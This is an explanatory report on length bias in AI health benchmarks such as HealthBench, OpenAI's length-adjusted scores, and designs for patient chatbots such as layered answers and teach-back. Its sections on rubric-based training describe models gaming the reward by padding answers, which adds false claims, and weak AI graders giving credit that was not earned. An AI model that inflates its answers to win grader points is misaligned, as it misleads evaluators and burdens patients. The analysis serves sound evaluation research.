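Human ratings are too slow to check every version of a model, so companies use benchmarks in which one AI model grades another's answers against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Most of a rubric's points are for what an answer contains, so longer answers tend to score higher, whether or not patients would learn more from them. Companies also use rubrics to train models, which can make the models' answers longer. In 2026 OpenAI began adjusting its health scores for length, and the adjustment changes which of its models scores best.

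### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Meeting a criterion can earn up to 10 points, or lose up to 10 if it describes something harmful or unwanted. An AI grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and then

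score = points for all criteria met ÷ total points available from positive criteria.

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and only 8% concern communication quality, which includes whether the answer is a suitable length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an AI model to sort the criteria in another way. By weight, 76.1% reward including something, such as a fact or a warning, and 22.5% depend on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

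An invented rubric for the question about lisinopril shows the effect:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to get emergency help if the face, lips or tongue swell | 10 |
| Says to ask before using a salt substitute that contains potassium | 8 |
| Says to ask before taking ibuprofen | 7 |
| Makes the three other essential points | 5 each |
| Mentions that the tablet can cause a dry cough | 4 |
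| Mentions blood tests for potassium and kidney function | 4 |
| Explains how the tablet lowers blood pressure | 2 |
| Includes a lot of unnecessary detail | −4 |

The positive criteria add up to 50 points. The earlier 48-word answer makes all six essential points and nothing else, so it earns 40 points and scores 80. A 900-word answer that meets every positive criterion but also includes unnecessary detail earns 46 points and scores 92. Even if the penalty for unnecessary detail were the maximum of 10 points, the two answers would tie.

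The chatbot doesn't see the rubric when it answers, so each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Suppose each added sentence has a 5% chance of earning five of the rubric's 50 points. On average, ten such sentences add about five points to a score out of 100, even though most of them probably earn nothing and the patient has to read them all. Like a simulated patient, the grader checks what the answer contains, not how much of it a person would take in.

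### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), which covers the model's safety and abilities, reports health scores adjusted for answer length. OpenAI had already described the method in its paper on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better if it adds valuable information, but points out that long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that a developer could raise scores by making answers longer without making them more useful.

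To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The adjustment is

adjusted score = raw score − s × (L − 2,000) / 500,

where L is the average length of the answers in characters and s is the number of points that 500 extra characters tend to add. An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them.

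| Benchmark | What it covers | s |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health conversations of many kinds | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | A more difficult subset | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Criteria that several physicians agreed were important | 0.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' own tasks | 1.47 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published in June, applies the adjustment to eight models. Two of them show how much it can matter. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and had a raw score of 64.2. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, averaged 1,764 characters and had a raw score of 55.6. The adjusted scores are

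GPT-5.1: 64.2 − 2.99 × 2,222/500 = 64.2 − 13.3 = 50.9

GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.6 + 2.99 × 236/500 = 55.6 + 1.4 = 57.0.

GPT-5.1 leads by 8.6 points before the adjustment and trails by 6.1 after it. The table adds four other models from the same card.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 characters (484 words) | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 (704) | 64.2 | 50.9 |
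| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 (441) | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 (379) | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 (386) | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 (294) | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Adjusting the scores for length moves GPT-5.1 from first to last of the six models and GPT-5.6 Sol from last to second. This suggests that the decline in the raw scores of OpenAI's models on health questions mostly reflects briefer answers rather than worse ones.

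The ranking reverses, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring higher than GPT-5.1, only if s, the penalty per 500 characters, is more than about 1.75 points. At HealthBench Professional's rate of 1.47, GPT-5.1 would still lead by more than a point.

The 2,000-character mark, by contrast, doesn't affect the ranking. If OpenAI moved it to 1,000, every model would lose the same 6 points. The mark is therefore a reference point for reporting scores, not an estimate of the ideal length.

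The adjustment also changes whether an extra sentence is worth adding. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, the penalty for a 100-character sentence is 0.6 points, slightly more than the half-point that the sentence in the invented example would gain on average. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, the penalty is only 0.3 points, so adding the sentence would still raise the score. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in its models' prompts, so the models can't aim for it directly during the test. But a company that chooses between versions of a model by adjusted rather than raw score will tend to pick versions that give shorter answers.

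### Scores for clinicians' questions

HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, including questions about patients' care, paperwork and medical research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 with or without the adjustment. Its raw score was 64.1, against 57.2, and its answers were shorter (3,228 characters, against 3,818), so a better model can meet more criteria in fewer words.

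OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the best models because it thinks HealthBench scores are close to the highest level that test can measure reliably. That makes sense for tracking the models' knowledge. But GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench Professional, which average about 540 words, are meant for clinicians. We can't use the scores or the smaller length penalty to decide how long an answer to a patient should be.

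In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published HealthBench values for GPT-6 Astra because it had configured the earlier evaluations incorrectly. Anthropic reports from safety testing that Claude Opus 5's answers in longer conversations tend to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous. The testing did not measure what people understood.

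### What the adjustment leaves out

The value of s describes how an AI grader's scores change when a model writes more. OpenAI did not estimate it by testing patients, so the 2.99 points do not measure how much less a patient understands after reading another 500 characters.

A penalty based on what patients understand could be larger or smaller than this one, and it would reward some additions. In Google's trial, for example, explaining difficult terms made the medical passages longer but probably helped readers, and a length penalty would count against those explanations. The adjustment also deducts the same amount for each added word, so going from 300 words to 383 is penalized as much as going from 900 to 983. Patients might manage the first increase easily but stop reading before they reach the second.

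Verbosity settings also change an answer's content. When a model writes more, it may add a warning the patient needs along with repetition. The length adjustment removes the average credit for both. An adjusted score is best read as a comparison with what OpenAI's models typically score at the same length.

On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians agreed were important, GPT-5.1 scored 95.8 with answers averaging 4,171 characters (about 700 words), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3 with answers averaging 1,740 (about 290 words). So most of the criteria that the longer answers met on the full benchmark may have been less important ones. But both scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for extra length to help, and these criteria are more general than a list of essential points about one medicine.

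Adjusting for length doesn't always change which model ranks first. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese. The median answer from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 506 characters to 1,905. Across both models, scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters.

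Zhao and colleagues' estimate is close to OpenAI's 2.99 points per 500 characters, but the match is probably a coincidence, because a Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter. When they used their estimate to adjust the scores of ten models, the ranking stayed the same on scenarios built from real laboratory reports and changed only slightly on the others. Length is most likely to determine which of two models ranks higher when their raw scores are similar but their answers differ greatly in length.

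### A system tuned to the penalty

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system that they adjusted to score well under the length penalty. It passes a clinician's question through several AI agents, which look up evidence, reason about the case, write the answer and check it. They tested it on all 525 HealthBench Professional tasks and compared the scores of answers of different lengths:

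| Length of answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 characters (330 words) | 47 |
| 2,000–3,000 (330–500 words) | 68 |
| 4,000–5,000 (670–830 words) | 71 |

According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, the shortest answers did worst because they left out facts that the rubrics required. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty was larger than the credit for extra content. But these were answers to different questions, and harder questions may need longer answers, so the table doesn't show that lengthening a particular answer to 4,500 characters would improve it. Differences between the questions might also explain the two peaks.

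Cruz and Rey-Blanco then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, although the longer range had scored slightly higher. They told it to cut filler but never drug names, doses or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the system's score, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader, rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

That gain would have been larger if the system had cut only filler. Removing 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. If both scores include the penalty, as the paper implies, the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, so the shorter answers met fewer criteria. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9 in the paper's table, although a footnote describes this as a rise. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so both changes could be due to chance.

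Other details of the test mattered more than length. Giving the system the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message raised its GPT-5.4 score by 6.3 points. Companies' scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable, even when adjusted for length.

The best-scoring lengths depend on the rubrics, the length penalty and this system. A larger penalty would favour shorter answers without changing how well clinicians could use them.

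### When models train on rubrics

Rubrics can be used to train models as well as to benchmark them. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, an AI grader scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If longer answers score higher, the model can learn to write more.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B in this way on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. They then tested it on HealthBench, which they had not used in training. Three AI judges, which were not given the rubrics, also compared the model's answers from before and after training, rating each quality from 1 to 7.

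| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 2,067 | 3,444 |
| HealthBench score | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Overall quality | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points while the answers became two-thirds longer. At OpenAI's rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters, the extra 1,377 characters would account for about 8.2 of those points. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the rate with its own, much stronger models, but it suggests that the added length could explain most of the improvement.

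On test questions like those used in training, the answers grew even more, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of these questions, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%. As the answers grew, they contained more claims, including more false ones, so a patient has more to remember and receives more false information.

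However, the judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length, because they were told to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. All of the judges were AI models, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. They describe the link between the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion and the growth in length as a correlation, and they did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent that growth.

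*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, January 2026) found that training on rubrics can also shorten answers. The researchers grouped HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks, such as writing up a patient's notes, into 29 general ones. During training, an AI model picked the criteria that suited each question. Answers averaged 683 tokens (word fragments) before training and 364 afterwards, or roughly 510 and 270 words. After training on the physicians' original criteria instead, they averaged 425 tokens.

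One of the 29 criteria is that an answer should not be long, redundant or full of unnecessary detail. It probably helped shorten the answers, because every selected criterion counted equally, so padding could lower the reward as much as a missing fact. But the answers also became shorter with the physicians' original criteria, so this general rule can't be the whole explanation.

The type of task may matter too. In one example, a user asked for a clinic note about a child's ear infection. The original model added examination findings that the user hadn't reported, while the trained model left them out, so the shorter note was more accurate. But a model answering a patient's open question about a new medicine has more true things to add.

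Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with rubrics that put 90.2% of their weight on including content and 8.6% on avoiding it, a more lopsided split than HealthBench's. Their model's answers also started out shorter than those in the other study, so they had more room to grow. Together, the studies suggest that answers grow longer because of what a rubric rewards, and that this growth isn't inevitable. Yang and colleagues caution that a short answer can still exploit a rubric, for instance with stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

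### Do graders reward length or content?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) found no sign that AI graders rewarded length for its own sake when they had a detailed standard to follow. If graders did reward length, a chatbot could raise its score by repeating itself. In the study, two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six versions then graded all the answers.

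Lin concludes that the graders gave credit for the criteria an answer covered. Answers that covered more were usually longer, so length correlated with score, at about 0.6 to 0.7 among answers to the same question. But one model's answers averaged about 520 characters and the other's about 230, and their average scores were nearly identical (86.8 and 87.5 out of 100). At the highest level of effort, the model with the shorter answers scored 5.5 points higher.

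This result is compatible with OpenAI's. A grader can be indifferent to length and still give higher scores to longer answers if the extra sentences meet more criteria. An exam question usually makes clear what the examiner wants, so extra words add few marks once the answer is complete. A patient who asks what she should know about lisinopril sets no such limit, so the chatbot has to guess what the rubric's writer had in mind. Lin's questions weren't about health, and no human marked the answers, so the experiment can't show how often graders of medical answers make mistakes.

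Less accurate graders sometimes give answers credit they haven't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders used during training with a panel of three stronger models. When the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, newly gave credit for a medical criterion, all three models rejected that credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% later on. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that mentions ibuprofen but doesn't tell the patient to ask before taking it.

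During training, answers grew to about four times their original length with the weaker medical grader and 2.8 times with the stronger one. A longer answer contains more passages that a weak grader could mistake for the right one, but the study didn't test whether this caused the difference.

The remedy depends on whether the benchmark rewards length itself or the extra content in longer answers. The developer needs a better grader if the current one gives credit for repetition or loosely related text, but if it correctly gives credit for minor facts, the rubric needs to change. For patients' questions, physicians could agree on the essential points in advance and give no credit for anything else. The 48-word answer about lisinopril would then score 100, and a longer answer with the same points could not score higher. The benchmark would still not measure whether patients took in those points.

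### Length bias from human preferences

Chatbots also learn to write long answers from training on human preferences. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to earn high scores from it. If people often choose longer answers because they contain more, as in many of the rating studies, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself.

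*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training and evaluation favor long answers. Reward models can give higher scores to longer answers even when the added text doesn't help. Methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, can also make answers longer. AI judges that compare answers without a rubric have a similar bias, and in one study GPT-4 systematically chose long, wrong answers over short, correct ones. Another analysis found that longer answers win such comparisons mainly because they contain more information, so the preference isn't always a mistake, though it is when the extra information is of no use to the reader.

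Models may also write more when they are uncertain. Borisov and colleagues cite a study in which wordier answers were often less accurate and came with signs of greater uncertainty. If this holds for health questions, the longest answers may sometimes be the least reliable.

Borisov and colleagues measured unnecessary length with 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a request for a country's capital. They set a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counted how many more characters each of 76 models wrote. The median excess differed about tenfold between models, so training on preferences doesn't make every chatbot equally wordy.

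A health version of this test would need a minimal answer that includes every essential point. For lisinopril, that could be the 48-word answer. Anything beyond it would count as excess, including both padding and useful reasons, such as why to ask before using a salt substitute. Finding out which extra sentences help would require testing readers.

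## Giving an answer in parts: summaries, follow-up questions and teach-back

A chatbot can vary the length of its answer by giving a short version and offering more, by asking a question first so that it can leave out what doesn't apply, or by checking what the patient has understood and explaining again only what she missed. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from consent forms and patients' conversations with nurses and doctors. It suggests that few readers open a second part, so the first part needs to contain every essential point.

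### A summary with the details behind it

US research rules already require a version of this design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), consent forms for federally funded studies must begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" that would help someone decide whether to take part, and the rest of the form must still give enough detail. The FDA has proposed the same wording for its own rules, according to the University of Iowa.

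The rule doesn't specify which information is key or how to present it, as *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020) points out. These choices can affect what people understand. Niyibizi, Speight and colleagues (2022), in *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, asked 753 people online to imagine deciding whether a relative with bleeding around the brain should join a study. With a standard key-information page, 44% understood that a computer would choose the treatment at random, compared with 59% with a simpler, more positive page. A third version added one line to the simpler page, saying that taking part cost nothing extra, and only 46% understood that the treatment would be chosen at random.

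One added line may have distracted readers from a more important fact, but the evidence for this is weak. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 68% of people who read the form with the standard page correctly answered the question about that fact. The two groups who read this same form differed by 24 points, which is more than any difference between the three pages.

### How many people open the second part

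The main objection to a layered answer is that patients don't know what they are missing, so they stop at the first part. Studies of online research information mostly support this:

- *Study information in levels.* In *Informing Potential Participants about Research*, 44 people could open as much detail as they wanted. Of these, 41% opened nothing and another 41% opened only some of the first level. Only 18% opened about as much as the usual paper sheet contained.
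- *A pregnancy research app.* According to *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, between 0.4% and 3.8% of users opened the "learn more" screen on each topic. The screen on risks was among the more popular.
- *An explanation after a study.* McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, emailed 5,892 people a link to a page about the study. About 24% visited the page and 9% went on to the results.
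- *The 71-word consent form.* As mentioned earlier, none of its readers asked for more information. Yet 83% couldn't recall the risks of taking part, according to *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*

Patients asked for the information, so they may read further than these people did. But the 71-word form shows that people can lack a basic fact without feeling the need to look for it.

*Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of putting information behind a link. The Swedish trial randomly assigned 2,437 people who wanted help to drink less to one of two groups. One group saw all the study information on one page. The other had to click one link to read about personal data and another to read about how the researchers would analyse and report the results. Two months later, 40% of the group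 with links didn't recall reading anything about personal data, compared with 30% of the one-page group. For the information about analysis and reporting, the figures were almost equal (43% and 42%).

The link therefore did some harm, but less than one might expect, probably because many people hadn't read the full page either. In *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies*, at most 9% of 7,378 people could plausibly have read the whole form. Only about half of the Swedish participants answered the later questions, and their recollections of what they had read weren't checked.

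Readers stop early in long answers too. The advantage of a layered answer is that the writer knows where most of them will stop. In the earlier invented example, patients scored 60% with the 80-word answer and 75% with the 300-word one. Suppose the chatbot puts the two essential points missing from the 80-word answer behind a link, and that a share f of patients open it and take in 90% of what they find. Their average score is then

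60% + 30% × f.

Half of the patients would have to open the link for the layered answer to score as well as the 300-word answer. If one in ten opened it, the score would be 63%. A layered answer works much better if it gives all six points first and puts only the background behind the link.

Having readers interact with a text may improve their understanding more than changing how it looks. Perrault and Keating (2018), in *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, tested seven layouts, with features such as bullets, bold text and diagrams, on 547 people and found no significant differences in reading or comprehension. Geier and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Consent for Online Research*, tested six versions of a consent form on 576 people. Readers of the most interactive version understood significantly more than readers of any other.

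### Asking a question before answering

A chatbot can leave more out of its answer when it has more information about the patient. In the earlier toy model, asking one clarifying question helped more than any change in length. Questions can also bring out symptoms that people forget to mention, a common problem in the Oxford study of chatbot users.

Sayres and colleagues at Google, whose interviews showed people skimming long answers, also tested this design. In their first round, they compared a prototype that answered at once with one that had to ask at least four questions first. Eight of ten participants preferred the one that asked questions first, and one said it was more like talking to a doctor.

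For a larger test, the researchers built a Wayfinding AI. It showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another, so that people wouldn't overlook the questions. Each of 130 people asked both this chatbot and Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash a health question of their own, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But they had no clear preference for which to use in future, and the researchers didn't test what they had understood.

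When people asked what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI, which asked follow-up questions, and 3.3 with Gemini. For other questions, such as how to manage a known condition, the difference was not significant. Turn counts don't show whether people read more or fewer words in total. The two chatbots also differed in layout, so the test can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the follow-up questions.

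Asking questions can backfire. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse when researchers simply told them to ask clarifying questions. Also, a patient's answer describes only her present situation. If the woman taking lisinopril says she doesn't use ibuprofen, the chatbot still needs to warn her about it, because she may buy some next month. The chatbot can safely leave out a warning based on her answer only if that answer is unlikely to change. A woman of 70, for instance, doesn't need the warning about pregnancy.

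### Teach-back

In *teach-back*, a clinician explains something and asks the patient to repeat it in her own words. If she has misunderstood, the clinician explains it again and checks once more. The first explanation can be short because the clinician adds detail only where the patient needs it. Teach-back can also reveal misunderstandings that the patient hasn't noticed.

The evidence that teach-back improves understanding is fairly consistent but not strong. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, of which 13 were on heart failure and only five were randomized trials. Patients most consistently improved in knowledge, looking after themselves and following their treatment. Results for hospital readmissions were mixed. In one study, patients remembered more but did not have significantly fewer readmissions.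 In another, readmissions within 30 days fell by 37%, but teach-back was only one part of the new care plan being tested.

*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine trials, all randomized, with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents and other caregivers gave children more accurate doses of medicine. Şenol and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate-certainty and the evidence on knowledge as low-certainty. Here too, teach-back usually came with other help. In one trial, parents also got plain-language instructions and a standard dosing syringe, so the gain may be due as much to the syringe as to the conversation. Şenol and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis of randomized trials in which the effects on knowledge varied.

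Clinicians use teach-back less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but did so 2.5% of the time. Training raised their actual use to 53%. A chatbot could use teach-back in every conversation, and the method seems to work remotely. *Patient Education and Counseling Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth*, a review of ten studies, found that teach-back was consistently linked to better knowledge and confidence.

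Teach-back is harder for a chatbot than for a nurse, because the patient can close the window instead of answering, and the chatbot has to judge from a typed sentence whether she has understood. The AI graders studied by Mahmoud and colleagues often gave full credit for partly correct answers. A chatbot that did the same might accept "be careful with painkillers" from a patient who should have said that she would ask before taking ibuprofen.

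### A chatbot trained on what a simulated patient learned

NoteAid-Chatbot explains hospital discharge notes to patients over several turns. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built it from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to suit mobile devices. They first trained it to imitate conversations that GPT-4o mini had written about 8,000 invented discharge notes. They then used reinforcement learning. The chatbot explained a note to a simulated patient, also played by GPT-4o mini, who then took a multiple-choice quiz on it. The reward was

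R = questions the simulated patient got right ÷ questions on the quiz.

Unlike the rubrics in the previous section, this reward depends only on what the reader gets right afterwards. The chatbot's replies became shorter during training, although the formula doesn't include length. Jang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information confused the simulated patient and lowered its score.

That result would be important if it held for people, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers limited each reply to 200 tokens (about 150 words), so a long reply could lose its ending. They also limited conversations to 20 turns, which favours getting to the point. As with DischargeSim, a simulated patient can't show how much harder a long reply is for a person to take in.

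Jang and colleagues also report that the trained chatbot covered six discharge topics, such as medicines and when to return to hospital, better than GPT-4.1 did. But they divided the number of times a reply covered a topic by the logarithm of the reply's length, so a short reply scores higher than a long one with the same content. The result therefore doesn't show that the shorter replies left nothing out.

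In the human test, 13 students played patients. Each spent 15 minutes in a text chat with a teacher who had the discharge note, then took a quiz on the note.

| Teacher | Students taught | Average health literacy score, out of 36 | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 5 | 33.2 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 34.3 | 71.9% |
| An expert | 4 | 35.8 | 75.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot teaches better than non-experts, but four or five students per group are far too few to establish that. If one of the chatbot's four students had scored 28 points lower, the chatbot group's lead would have disappeared. The groups with higher health literacy also scored higher on the quiz, so health literacy could explain the whole pattern. No group simply read a written summary, so the test can't show whether conversation works better than a single good answer.

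Students in the test often asked several questions in one message. The human teachers dealt with each in turn, but the chatbot couldn't adapt in the same way because its training conversations had followed a strict pattern.

### The lisinopril answer in layers

Information belongs in the first part of a layered answer if nothing would prompt the patient to look it up later, or if by then it would be too late to act on it.

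| Information | Part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get emergency help for a swollen face, lips or tongue | First | There may be no time to look it up |
| Take one tablet a day | First | She needs it straight away |
| Keep taking it when you feel well | First | Feeling well may seem a good reason to stop |
| Stand up slowly | First | She might fall before she thinks of asking |
| Ask before using ibuprofen or a salt substitute with potassium | First | Both seem harmless, so nothing would prompt her to check |
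| Speak to a doctor if pregnancy is possible | First, unless the chatbot knows it doesn't apply | She may not suspect a risk |
| What to do about a missed tablet | Later | She will know that she missed it |
| Dry cough and other common side effects | Later | She can ask if she notices one |
| Blood tests | Later | She can ask when the clinic arranges them |
| How the tablet works | Later | Her safety doesn't depend on it |

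The first part could then read:

> Get emergency help if your face, lips or tongue swell. Take one tablet a day, and keep taking it even when you feel well. Stand up slowly, because the tablet can make you dizzy. Ask your pharmacist before you take ibuprofen or use a salt substitute that contains potassium. If you are pregnant or might become pregnant, speak to your doctor before taking the tablet. You can also ask me about a missed tablet, a dry cough and other common side effects, blood tests, or how the tablet works. Do you take any other medicines?

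This is 93 words, which takes about half a minute to read at 175 words a minute. It has all six essential points and the pregnancy warning. The emergency comes first because people remember best what they read first. The question comes last, on its own line, so that she doesn't miss it.

The list of further topics partly answers the objection that patients don't know what to ask. Even if a patient never opens any of them, she can learn from the label "a dry cough and other common side effects" that a cough could come from the tablet, which she couldn't learn from a button labelled "Learn more".

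If she replies that she takes potassium supplements, the next message can warn her about them. The chatbot could then use teach-back for the most dangerous point by asking what she would do if her lips began to swell. Checking her understanding of every point would feel like an exam, and she might leave before the end.

### When urgency or literacy changes the design

In an emergency, the chatbot should give the instruction first. If the woman writes that her tongue is swelling, the first reply should tell her to call an ambulance and nothing else. A prototype that asks four questions before it answers may suit someone with a long-standing itch, but here the delay could kill her. Sometimes the chatbot can't tell how urgent a problem is without asking. With a severe headache, for instance, it matters whether the pain came on suddenly. The chatbot can combine the question and the instruction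 by saying, "If it came on suddenly, call an ambulance now."

Layered answers may be harder for people with limited literacy, because they have to notice there is more to read and work out which topic they need. When Sayres and colleagues hid the answer behind a button in their third round, some participants didn't realise they could open it, and everyone preferred to see it from the start. In the larger test, 61% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and NoteAid-Chatbot's human testers were all students with good health literacy, so the results may overstate how well either design would work for weaker readers.

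Teach-back could help these readers most, because it can reveal a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. But typing an explanation is hard for someone who struggles to write, so a chatbot would do better to let them speak. For practical tasks, clinicians use a version called show-back, in which, for example, a parent demonstrates how to measure a dose. A text chatbot can't watch that, so a parent who is unsure of a child's dose still needs a pharmacist or nurse.
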